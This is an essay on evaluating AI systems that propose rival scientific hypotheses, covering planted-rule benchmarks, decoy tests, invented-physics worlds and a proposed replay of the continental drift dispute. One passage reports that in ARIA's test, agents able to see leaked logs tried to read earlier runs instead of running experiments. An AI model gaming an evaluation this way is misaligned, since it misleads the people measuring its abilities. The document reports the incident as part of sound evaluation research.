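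A test can also score recovery without comparing wording. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system that proposes mathematical models of human thinking and designs experiments to test them. Its developers removed one model from the system's starting set, simulated answers from it, and measured how closely the best model the system found matched those answers. That model consistently matched them more closely than the best model in the starting set did. This method doesn't need a language-model judge, but a model with the wrong mechanism would still get a full score if it made the same predictions.

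### What makes a planted rule hard to find

Liu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, using a method that keeps a bank of hypotheses and adds new ones when the old ones fail. On the easiest datasets, with one true feature and no noise or distractors, HDR was 93.8% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 87.5% for ordinary Llama 3.1, 81.3% for Qwen 2.5 and 75.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

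Noise cut the DeepSeek model's HDR to 40.0% and GPT-4o-mini's to 36.2%. Distractors lowered them about as much, to 38.3% and 41.7%. Rules that combined two conditions were not much harder than rules with one, and Qwen and Llama scored higher on them. Liu and colleagues take the improvement to mean that these two models are good at finding interactions between features. But every score for one and two conditions is a multiple of 1/16, so the improvement may amount to two hypotheses per model. With three or four conditions all the models did much worse, and the best scored 38.8%.

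The later reasoning model o3 averaged 0.52 on a subset of the planted datasets. No scores for 2026 models seem to exist, so these percentages are better evidence of which conditions make a rule hard to find than of what current systems can do.

A high HDR doesn't always mean that the generator learned anything from the data. When Liu and colleagues asked for hypotheses from the task description alone, every model scored above 50% on the easy versions of the college-admission and shoe-sales tasks, but none reached 20% on the election and personality tasks. The high scores were possible without seeing the answers because the designers had planted rules close to the models' prior assumptions, such as that good grades help an applicant. A tester should therefore run the generator once without data and report how much the data add to its score.

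Liu and colleagues also reversed the admission rules, so that the college admits students with an F in Math. When the rules were simple, every model except GPT-4o-mini still found them. With more features or deeper combinations, average HDR fell below 15%. The models could give up an expectation when the contrary pattern was obvious, but mostly failed to when it was harder to find.

### Giving the generator a decoy

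HypoBench tests the ability to generate explanations in general, whereas a rival generator starts from somebody's favoured hypothesis. To adapt a planted-truth test for a rival generator, the tester plants a rule in the data, writes a false decoy hypothesis that fits most of the data, presents it as the favoured hypothesis, and asks for the strongest rivals. The score is recall at k, which is how often the planted rule appears among the generator's top k rivals.

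Suppose the planted rule requires an A in Math and at least one publication, and the decoy requires only the A. Of 20 applicants, eight have both, two have an A but no publication, and ten have no A. The rules disagree only on the two with an A but no publication, and the college rejects both, as the planted rule predicts. Noise reverses two of the other 18 decisions. The planted rule therefore fits 18 of the 20 decisions, and the decoy fits 16.

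The odds between two such rules depend only on the applicants for whom they predict different decisions. If r of those decisions fit the planted rule, w fit the decoy, and noise reverses a decision with probability ε, then

posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − ε)/ε)^(r − w)

With ε = 0.1, each such decision multiplies the odds in the planted rule's favor by 9, so at equal priors the planted rule is 81 times as probable as the decoy. A strawman rule, that the college admits only legacy applicants, fits 11 of the 20 decisions. If these three are the only candidates, their posterior probabilities are about 0.988 for the planted rule, 0.012 for the decoy and 0.0000002 for the strawman. A generator that offers only the strawman has a strength gap of 0.988, while one that offers the planted rule has a gap of zero.

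The prior matters too. If the publication requirement had seemed 200 times less likely than the simple rule beforehand, the odds in its favour would be 81 to 200, and the simple rule, the decoy, would remain more probable. The planted rule would still be the strongest rival, with a posterior of about 0.29, because it only has to be more probable than the other rivals, not the favourite. But the tester needs to do this calculation for every dataset before using it, because in a small or noisy sample some other rule may fit better than the planted one by chance. A generator that correctly proposed that other rule would then lose marks.

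Three further precautions would make the score easier to interpret. Running the generator on the same data without the decoy would show whether it misses the rule because the favourite misleads it or because it can't find the rule at all. Varying how the decoy differs from the truth would stop a generator from succeeding by mechanically adding a condition to whatever hypothesis it receives. The favourite should also be true in some cases, because a generator that always makes its rival sound better is of no use to a researcher whose favourite is correct.

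No published study appears to have run this test on a rival generator. The closest is *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), in which learners work out the meanings of invented words from scenes. For one word, the experimenter showed only the 24 scenes out of 32 in which the decoy meaning "red triangle" and the true meaning agree. A statistical learner limited to such scenes chose the decoy every time, because both meanings fitted perfectly and its tie-breaking rule selected the simpler one. A protocol that could also test other scenes eliminated the decoy in every run, after an average of 40.6 exchanges, compared with 13.4 for a simpler decoy for another word. The experiment measures how long a decoy survives, which would be useful to measure alongside recall. But nobody told the learner that the decoy was the favourite or asked it for a rival.

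### When the better-supported answer looks wrong

A model's background knowledge can act as a decoy even when no one states it. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) presents a puzzle in which the evidence slightly favours one answer and expected biology favours another.

In the puzzle, 12 laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments. A copying accident has reversed all the results from some laboratories, so that their increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for an experiment they share, the accident reversed both laboratories' results or neither's. If they report opposite directions, it reversed exactly one laboratory's results. Each conclusion is an XOR constraint, a statement that two yes-or-no values are equal or that they differ. The puzzle has 24 constraints: 22 of these, plus two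 that each give the true state of one laboratory (reversed or not).

No assignment of "reversed" and "unchanged" to the laboratories satisfies every constraint. In each of the 48 cases, Zeevi and colleagues checked all 4,096 assignments to make sure that exactly one satisfies 23 constraints, exactly one satisfies 22, and the rest satisfy at most 21. This ensures that the planted answer is the best-supported one. A decoy test would need the same check.

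The models saw each puzzle either as bare constraints or as 44 short laboratory reports. In one version of the reports, the runner-up implies more of the results a biologist would expect. In a neutral version, Zeevi and colleagues reversed both reports of each selected experiment. This doesn't change whether the two laboratories agree, so the constraints stay the same, but it removes the biological preference. The table shows how many of the 48 cases ended in each answer.

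| Model | Best-supported answer, bare constraints | Best-supported answer, biology favours runner-up | Runner-up, biology favours runner-up | Best-supported answer, neutral biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 31 | 15 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 13 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 6 | 25 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 13 | 34 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 15 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 0 | 42 | 33 |

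With bare constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. In the prose version whose biology favoured the runner-up, Opus 5 found the best-supported answer in only 27% of cases, and nearly all its other answers were the runner-up. In the prose version with neutral biology, it found the best-supported answer in 79% of cases and chose the runner-up once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65% when the biology favoured the runner-up and 77% when it was neutral, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.21).

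Opus 5 can solve the puzzle, so the prose must affect how it reads or weighs the evidence. Asking it to put the reports into formal terms first raised its score from 13 cases to 21. Adding a sentence explaining that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment raised it to 44. The same sentence raised Opus 4.8's score only from 27 to 33 and didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they can't say which step went wrong.

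Choosing the runner-up may not always be a mistake. If each constraint has a 5% chance of being wrong, satisfying one more multiplies an answer's odds by 19. The runner-up matched expected biology in 15 to 21 more reports, or roughly eight to ten experiments. If effects go in the expected direction just 60% of the time, eight more matches multiply the runner-up's odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26. On those assumptions, the runner-up is slightly more probable. According to the prompts, one relation might be inconsistent, and read strictly, this excludes the runner-up because it breaks two constraints. But real reports come without such a guarantee, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. A language model also suggested the expected directions, and nobody checked them against real biology.

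The strongest rival to a conventional hypothesis will often look implausible. A rival generator that relies on what usually happens may leave it out even when the evidence supports it, and a reader couldn't tell from a list of sensible-looking rivals that one was missing. A tester can distinguish this failure from reasonable caution by making the evidence too strong for any sensible prior to overturn. On the same assumptions, an advantage of five constraints instead of one would correspond to odds of about 2.5 million to one. Zeevi and colleagues also asked for a single answer. A model that chose the runner-up might have put the best-supported answer second on a list of five, but nobody has tested this.

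### Worlds with different laws

Background knowledge points even more strongly to the wrong answer when a test invents its own laws of nature. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave models descriptions of everyday events in worlds with different physics. In the simplest world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The models received 12 such observations and had to propose rules that explain them all, without using words like "mass", "inertia" or "friction".

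Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. In each attempt, the model induced the rules, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, predicted outcomes in new situations, and reviewed its own work. To pass in the F = mv world, an attempt had to succeed at each of the first three steps and produce a well-organised set of rules. Six of the 15 attempts passed.

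That figure understates how often the models found the hidden law. Eleven of the 15 attempts passed the first stage, including all five by Claude and all five by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 later failed three attempts only because its rules were redundant or poorly connected, and Claude failed two when it rewrote rules it had already stated correctly. Gemini, by contrast, read ordinary physics, F = ma, into observations that contradict it in four of its five attempts. A tester who wants to know whether a generator can propose an unfamiliar explanation should use the first-stage result instead of the composite.

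Attempts in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics also passed 6 times out of 15. The models had certainly met this theory before, nearly always described as wrong. No attempt passed in "Decay World", where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models nearly always predicted the right direction of change, but often got the amount wrong by reverting to standard physics. A model may therefore state a rival hypothesis correctly but still base its predictions on the favoured theory, and an experiment based on those predictions would fail to distinguish the two theories.

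ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the model runs its own experiments. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds research. Its system, Albert, has one agent that proposes several hypotheses, one that picks which to test, and one that operates simulated instruments. Albert has up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five hidden rules.

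GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, but Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 found all but one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules there were not found by any model ARIA tried.

These scores are generous because ARIA counts the best of three runs and does not penalise wrong rules. A model that solves a world in 30% of its runs would get full credit for it about 66% of the time. ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data, but early runs leaked through old logs. Agents that could see these logs tried to read earlier attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from each other.

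### Tests that cannot hurt the favourite

An agent that collects its own data can also fail to reject a false hypothesis it favours because it chooses the wrong tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a task that the psychologist Peter Wason gave people in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule, and they tried to find it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8-10-12 hears "yes", and would hear "yes" for every other triple that fits the guess. Testing 1-7-20 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess because 1-7-20 doesn't fit it.

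Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a starting triple that fit four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed a rule and then tested a triple. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, which is effectively recall at 45. They measured bias as the ratio of tested triples that broke the currently guessed rule to those that fit it.

Eleven combinations of model and reasoning mode succeeded in 6% to 73% of games, and those that ran more forbidden tests generally succeeded more often. But the ratio can't fully explain success, because switching on step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's success from 23% to 34% even though its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Testing a triple that the guess allows can also be useful, because if the true rule is narrower than the guess, the triple can get a "no" and refute it. The hidden rules in this study were mostly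 broad, which favours forbidden tests.

Two prompts borrowed from psychology helped. One has the model construct a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. The other, "Dual-Goal", has it state two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the average for the six models that reasoned step by step. For the five that did not, Dual-Goal reduced average success from about 19% to 13%. Tracking a second rule seems to help only models that can reason about both.

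Neither prompt supplies a real rival. The second rule in Dual-Goal is just the opposite of the first, so it adds no new explanation. A rival generator might help more, because a rival like "any increasing numbers" gives the model a specific reason to test 1-7-20. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test whether giving the model such a rival works better than telling it to think in opposites, but this would be easy to test in the same game.

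### Choosing better than proposing

If the planted rule is missing from a generator's list, the generator may have failed to come up with the rule or may have rated it weak. The number game, another task from psychology, distinguishes these cases. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and infers which set they came from. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a Bayesian model that assigns higher likelihood to smaller sets, provided they contain all the examples. If the examples are 2 and 8, their probability is (1/7)² under the seven powers of two and (1/50)² under the 50 even numbers, so they are about 51 times as likely under the powers of two. A model that ranks the two sets correctly when given both can still omit powers of two when it has to make its own list.

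*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) found a difference of this kind in machine learning. The hypotheses were claims about neural networks, and the experimenters could check whether each one was true by looking up recorded benchmark results. Claims that the generator selected were true more often than claims it produced directly. The selected claims also tended to be ones that a panel of language models doubted, so filtering by the panel's opinion would have discarded some of the best.

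Selection improved the results mostly by removing near misses, claims with the right direction but too small an effect to count as true. Runs averaged 0.44 near misses with selection and 0.97 without. The 240 hypotheses in one part of the study contained only 93 distinct claims, and a few recurring claims produced much of the gain. The model was choosing better among familiar ideas, which is useful but won't add a rival that nobody proposed.

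Models can also misjudge their own work. In Zhang's invented worlds, a model reviewing its own flawed attempt reported no error at least two thirds of the time. A decoy test should therefore measure both how well a model proposes rivals and how well it judges them, first by asking for rivals and then, in a separate session, by asking the model to rank a list that includes the planted rule. A wider search is the remedy if the model ranks the rule first but never proposes it, but it won't help if the model proposes the rule and then ranks it last.

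### Rules that someone could imagine

Test designers can plant only rules they can express, so these tests reward a generator for finding rules the designers already thought of. Planted datasets can't include the kind of rival hypothesis that needs a concept nobody has yet, though some of the most important rivals in science have been of that kind.

Drawing rules at random is a partial answer. HypoBench's weights and decision trees are randomly generated, so a tree can combine features in ways the designers would never have thought of. But the features still come from a prepared list, so a generator may have to detect that publications matter, but it never has to come up with the idea of a publication.

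Another answer is to plant rules that defy expectation, like the reversed admission rules and the invented physics. These show whether a generator can propose rules that contradict its prior expectations. But "admit students with an F in Math" uses the same vocabulary as the rule it reverses, and F = mv takes one line to write. Decay World departs more radically from expectation, but a person designed it too.

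Language models also helped to build several of these tests. They wrote the features for HypoBench, the experiments for Zeevi and colleagues, and most of the number rules for Jhaveri and colleagues, who replaced one rule in each set of four with one from earlier human studies. ARIA raises the concern that games built with a model's help may favour models. This concern is reasonable, because a model asked for "plausible rules" will tend to supply rules that similar models easily think of. Rules written by people, or sampled from a grammar by a program, would be a useful comparison.

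Liu and colleagues reply that planted datasets are meant to diagnose specific weaknesses, not to predict success on real problems. That is a fair defence, but it means that failure on these datasets is stronger evidence than success. A generator that can't find a two-condition rule in clean data is unlikely to find a subtler one in a messy field, but success shows only that a generator can find the kind of rule someone thought to plant.

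## Continental drift: replaying a dispute whose winner is known

Past scientific disputes provide test cases with hidden answers that the test designer doesn't have to invent. In a historical replay, the tester gives a generator only the evidence available at a past date, then checks whether it proposes the hypothesis that scientists later accepted. The dispute over continental drift suits this test because it had several serious rival hypotheses, lasted about fifty years, and ended within a year or two of the decisive evidence.

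### The dispute

Most nineteenth-century theories of how mountains formed started from a cooling, shrinking Earth, whose crust wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess argued that as the Earth shrank, parts of the crust also collapsed to form oceans, so land that once joined Africa to South America could now lie under the Atlantic. The American James Dana thought instead that continents and oceans had kept their places since they first formed, a view known as permanence.

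Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes three findings that undermined contraction theory by the early twentieth century. Folded rocks in the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of shortening, far more than cooling could produce. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material (isostasy), so a continent couldn't simply sink and become ocean floor. Physicists discovered that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth, which removed the reason for assuming steady cooling.

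In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the historical literature, sets out his evidence. The coastlines and rock sequences on the two sides of the Atlantic match. Africa and South America share many fossil species up to the Cretaceous period and far fewer after it. Ice sheets left deposits of the same age in South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, India and Australia. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere while the north was tropical. Wegener suggested that tidal forces and a weak force pushing away from the poles had moved the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and others showed that these forces were much too small.

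Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, blames the rejection of drift entirely on the lack of an adequate mechanism. Oreskes calls this standard explanation false, because geologists seriously debated several mechanisms. Arthur Holmes published the most successful one in 1929, arguing that radioactive heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer below the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. Geologists also accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s while the force that moves the plates was still unknown, which supports Oreskes. The review takes this point from the philosopher Rachel Laudan.

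Geologists who believed the continents were fixed explained the shared fossils with land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener objected that light continental rock can't sink into denser ocean floor. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed narrower land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, that had risen and subsided. Oreskes calls this "patently ad hoc", since the only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they had to explain. Even so, the proposal largely ended the debate in North America.

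American geologists cited the method of multiple working hypotheses, which Thomas Chamberlin had recommended in 1890, as one reason for rejecting drift. According to Oreskes, they thought Wegener had started with one theory and then looked for support. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, cite a less flattering account by the philosopher Ronald Giere. Giere thought Chamberlin's son Rollin, who listed eighteen objections to drift in 1926, cared more about defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than about following his father's method.

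In the 1950s, physicists used the magnetism of old rocks to work out where the north pole had been. Keith Runcorn's group at first preferred a rival hypothesis to drift, that the poles had moved and the continents had not. In that case, rocks from Europe and North America should give the same path for the pole. Instead, they gave two paths that differed consistently. The difference disappeared if the continents had once been joined, and Runcorn changed his mind. Most geologists didn't know the technique well enough to be persuaded.

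In 1962 Harry Hess published the hypothesis of sea-floor spreading, which holds that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, moves outward, and sinks at deep trenches. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out in 1963 that, because the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, a spreading floor would contain parallel strips of normally and reversely magnetised rock, symmetrical about the ridge. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected it. In April 1966 Walter Pitman presented a magnetic profile across a Pacific ridge with this symmetry, and by the following spring American opinion was shifting fast.

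### Three dossiers

A replay could cut off the evidence at three points in this story. The dossier for each point would contain observations and physical arguments, including those against drift, but no hypothesis except the favoured one, so that the generator could not copy Wegener. The wording would also have to be neutral, because a phrase like "fossils from before the separation" would reveal the answer.

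| Cut-off | Favoured hypothesis | Evidence in the dossier | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1926 | Continents are fixed, and wide land bridges have sunk | Matching coasts, rocks and fossils; old ice deposits in warm regions; isostasy; radioactive heat; earthquake waves that indicate a rigid mantle; the weakness of tidal forces | The continents have moved horizontally relative to one another |
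| End of 1936 | Continents are fixed, and narrow links rose and sank | As above, plus Holmes's argument that a mantle can be rigid during earthquakes and still flow over long periods | The same |
| Mid-1963, before Vine and Matthews published | Continents and ocean floors are permanent, and the magnetic strips are bands of different rock | As above, plus the two pole paths; a worldwide system of ridges with high heat flow; no ocean sediment older than the mid-Cretaceous; field reversals; magnetic strips on the sea floor | Sea floor forms at the ridges, moves outward and records the reversals |

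The first two replays test whether a generator can find a hypothesis that a well-read geologist could have named but most American geologists dismissed. They don't test invention, since Wegener had published drift years earlier. The 1963 replay does require a new hypothesis. Morley reached the same idea independently of Vine and Matthews, so the evidence was clearly sufficient, and it would be fair to count a miss against the generator. An easier version would add Hess's hypothesis of seafloor spreading to the dossier, so the generator would only have to infer that spreading produces magnetic strips.

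### Partial hits

"Plate tectonics" would be a poor target for the earlier dates because plates include ocean floor as well as continents, so a strict matcher would mark Wegener's own hypothesis as a miss. Some historians would also treat the two hypotheses as different. Robert Muir Wood, whose argument the review summarises, denies that drift was even an ancestor of plate tectonics. The review's counterargument is that Hess, Wilson and Vine did work with the idea of drift.

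Dividing the target into separate claims is safer. For 1926 and 1936, Movement is 1 if the continents move relative to one another under the rival hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. Cause is 1 if slow currents in the mantle carry them, 0.5 if the layer beneath them gives way but something else drives the motion, and 0 if the rival includes no cause or one that the dossier rules out.

| Rival | Movement | Cause |
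|---|---|---|
| Tidal and polar forces push continents through the ocean floor (Wegener) | 1 | 0 |
| Continents slide downhill over a glassy layer (Reginald Daly) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Radioactive heat periodically melts the layer beneath, and weak forces then move the continents (John Joly) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Convection currents carry the continents (Holmes) | 1 | 1 |
| The poles wander, but the continents keep their relative positions | 0 | 0 |

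Recall at k would depend on Movement alone, and the average Cause score of the hits would be reported separately. Geologists accepted that plates move before they knew what drives them, so requiring a generator to supply the correct driving force would set a higher standard than geologists did.

For 1963, the two claims are that the sea floor spreads and that it records magnetic reversals. The rival hypothesis that the Earth is expanding would earn both points if expansion adds new floor at the ridges, because that would also produce symmetrical strips. This rival had serious supporters, and J. Tuzo Wilson worked on expansion, contraction and convection at the same time before he helped to found plate tectonics. The tester needs a third claim, that old floor sinks at the trenches, to distinguish expansion from the hypothesis that won.

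Three dossiers from one dispute are closely related, so even a perfect score on all of them would be weak evidence of high recall. A useful estimate of recall would need dozens of disputes.

### The winner and the strongest rival

The eventual winner of a dispute may not have been the strongest rival on the evidence available at the time. Fano and Macchia tried to calculate how strong a hypothesis continental drift was in the early 1930s. They gave it a prior probability of 0.05, because it was speculative and people tend to prefer a static picture, then estimated how probable each kind of evidence was with and without drift.

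| Evidence | Probability if continents drift | Probability if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift was not rational, and that geologists should at least have pursued it.

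They also say small changes to the prior make little difference, but the posterior depends heavily on some of the other numbers. The 0.1 for fossils reflects their low opinion of land bridges. A geologist who found the narrow links reasonable might have put it at 0.5, which lowers the posterior for drift to 0.46. The calculation also multiplies the ratios as if the kinds of evidence were independent, which Fano and Macchia admit is only approximately true. If past climates and fossils together deserved a ratio of 9 instead of 81, the posterior would be 0.32. The physicist James Trefil thinks scientists of the 1930s and 1940s "were quite right to reject continental drift". He notes that Wegener's evidence for Greenland's movement had a measurement error larger than the claimed movement.

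This disagreement can reverse a generator's score. Suppose that in the 1936 replay the favoured hypothesis is the older contraction theory, and the reference pool contains drift and the narrow land bridges. Suppose also that contraction has a negligible probability and the bridges have all the probability that drift doesn't. With 0.5 for the fossils, drift has a strength of 0.46 and the bridges 0.54. A generator that offers only drift then has perfect recall and a strength gap of 0.08, while one that offers only the bridges has zero recall and a gap of zero. With Fano and Macchia's numbers, the second generator's gap would be 0.62.

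If the land bridges are the favoured hypothesis, as in the 1936 dossier, drift is the strongest rival under both sets of numbers because the pool has no other serious candidate. A tester who can't settle the strengths should therefore choose as the favourite the leading hypothesis that later lost. In a dispute between two main hypotheses, the winner is then usually the strongest rival, but with three or four serious hypotheses the tester still has to estimate strengths.

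*The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* (Thagard and Nowak, 1988) compares the two sides without assigning probabilities to the evidence. It uses a program called ECHO, which is based on the seven principles of the theory in *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989). A person enters which hypotheses explain which observations, and ECHO builds a network in which propositions that cohere activate each other and propositions that conflict suppress each other. ECHO then updates the network repeatedly until the activations settle. Hypotheses that end with a high activation count as accepted.

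Drift was highly coherent from Wegener's perspective, but from his opponents' perspective it conflicted with much that was generally known. A tester could likewise build one set of inputs from each side's publications and report both results. A rival that does well on its opponents' inputs is strong by any standard. But ECHO's activations aren't probabilities, so they can rank rivals but can't measure the gap in strength between them on the posterior scale.

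### Hindsight

Everyone who builds a drift dossier knows how the dispute ended, and this can influence which standards, evidence and disputes they choose.

Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, propose a method that limits the first of these. It sets the prior of a physical theory by counting the well-tested structural rules the theory breaks without independent justification. By default, each violation multiplies the theory's prior weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. They applied the method by hand to four historical disputes, counting only rules that physicists had validated before each dispute.

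The verdict still depends on the date chosen. General relativity breaks about four rules of the physics of 1900, so its weight is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. By 1915 special relativity was among the validated theories, and Newton's gravity was the theory that broke the rules, with prior odds of about 7 to 1 against it. Jimenez and colleagues argue that 1915 is the right date but admit that hindsight could bias the exercise. Anyone running a replay should fix the cut-off date and the standards before calculating a score.

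Jimenez and colleagues' least successful case is the most useful for continental drift. Until 1957, many physicists treated parity, the symmetry between a process and its mirror image, as a general rule. An experiment that year showed that the weak nuclear force violates parity, so a prior that included the rule would have favoured the wrong hypothesis. Jimenez and colleagues reply that nobody had tested the rule for that force, so it didn't belong on the list. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang made the same argument in 1956, before the experiment, so the reply doesn't look like an excuse.

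The rigidity of the mantle was a similar rule. Earthquake waves had shown that the mantle is rigid under brief stresses, but Wegener and Holmes argued that it could still flow under much longer ones. A reasonable policy for a replay is to let the tester narrow an accepted rule only if someone had argued for the exception in print before the cut-off.

The evidence dossier should also use sources from both sides of the dispute, such as Wegener's book and the papers from the 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists, which according to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* cemented the consensus against drift. A dossier from a modern textbook would make drift look stronger than it did at the time, because modern accounts feature Wegener's fossils and coastlines, which have held up well, and leave out his errors. For example, he thought that Europe and North America had finally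 separated in the Quaternary, the last 2.6 million years, which is tens of millions of years too late.

The choice of disputes may cause the largest bias. People remember disputes in which an outsider defeated the establishment, so a generator that always proposed the most unorthodox rival would do well on a test made of famous cases. Jimenez and colleagues cite estimates that the rule-breaking model won in 20% to 40% of resolved cases in modern particle physics and cosmology. By those estimates, a generator that always backed the rule-breaking model would score 20% to 40% on a representative sample from those fields, but it could score 100% on a test made only of revolutions. The tester could avoid this bias by listing every dispute in one year's issues of a review journal before looking up how each ended.

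### Kelvin and the missing physics

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated from the flow of heat through the Earth's crust that the planet had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago. He also calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because the largest energy source he knew of was the gravitational energy of the matter that formed it. Many geologists thought the rocks and fossils required more time, and they were right, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

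The Sun's energy comes from nuclear fusion. In 1862 nobody had discovered radioactivity, let alone the atomic nucleus, so failing to propose fusion wouldn't be a fault in a generator. At most, it could have proposed that the Sun has some unknown source of energy. Kelvin himself allowed for that possibility, but it includes no mechanism and leads to no experiment, so it shouldn't count as a hit.

The dispute about the Earth's age is a fairer test, at least if the generator is given the evidence available in 1895. That year Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out that the planet could be billions of years old if its interior carried heat outward more easily than surface rock does. His explanation required no new physics, so an evaluator could reasonably mark the generator down for missing it, but not for missing fusion.

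The tester should therefore count a miss only if someone proposed the target from much the same evidence around the cut-off date, which shows that it could have been found. Holmes meets this condition for convection in 1936, and Morley for the magnetic strips in 1963. The drawback is that the condition excludes rivals that people could have thought of but didn't.

### What a language model already knows

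The replay described here is a proposed design. Thagard and Nowak, like Jimenez and colleagues, evaluated hypotheses that people had supplied. In *Quantum Abduction*, Pareschi (2025) uses continental drift to illustrate how a reasoning system could keep two rival hypotheses under consideration until better evidence arrives, but he doesn't run a system on the case.

Current language models are trained on text that says the continents move, so proposing drift from the 1926 dossier would show little skill. One remedy is to use models trained only on text from before the cut-off. An easier check is to run the generator on a second dossier with altered evidence, in which the southern continents have unrelated rocks and fossils and their ice deposits date from different periods. If the generator ranked drift first in 95 of 100 runs on the real dossier and in 90 of 100 on the altered one, its high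 score on the real dossier would come almost entirely from memory.

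## Keeping the answer from the generator: models trained on old text and an unpublished result

An altered dossier can show that a generator is reciting continental drift from memory, but not whether the generator could have worked out the hypothesis from the evidence. To learn that, the tester has to keep the answer from the generator. The easiest way to try is to tell a modern model that the year is 1926 and that it must ignore everything that came later.

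### Telling a model to forget

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested a mild version of this instruction. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it when each book appeared, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to date prose, then estimated each text's date. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. When asked to continue a 1913 passage about photography, GPT-4o mentioned wildlife photographers and candid portraits.

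The distance between the two sets of dates, where zero means identical distributions, was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one sample passage and 0.350 when it was given twenty. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period passages worked better, bringing it down to 0.002, but people could still tell its answers from real period text more reliably than the dating model could. When experts saw one real period passage beside three model answers, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

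These experiments measure prose style, which newer models may imitate better. But a model that writes like a geologist of 1926 still has information about plate tectonics in its weights. Underwood and colleagues found that up to a fifth of some models' outputs contained disclaimers of the form "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the information the model was supposed to lack.

The instruction can also lower a score unfairly. A model that recognises drift as a later discovery may leave it out to comply, and the tester would record a miss that doesn't reflect the model's ability to find rivals. The output alone doesn't show whether a model recalled a rival, reasoned its way to it or withheld it, so a prompt of this kind can't serve as a control.

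### The Einstein test

The thorough alternative is to train a model that has never seen the answer. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) cite his question as a reason for building such models.

In the Einstein test, developers first submit their system's design and training method. An expert committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it, and the system may learn only from this. The testers describe the problem as scientists saw it at the time, without pointing to clues whose importance became clear only afterwards. The system may request experimental data, and the experts supply whatever the technology of the period could have produced. The run ends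 when the system claims success, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

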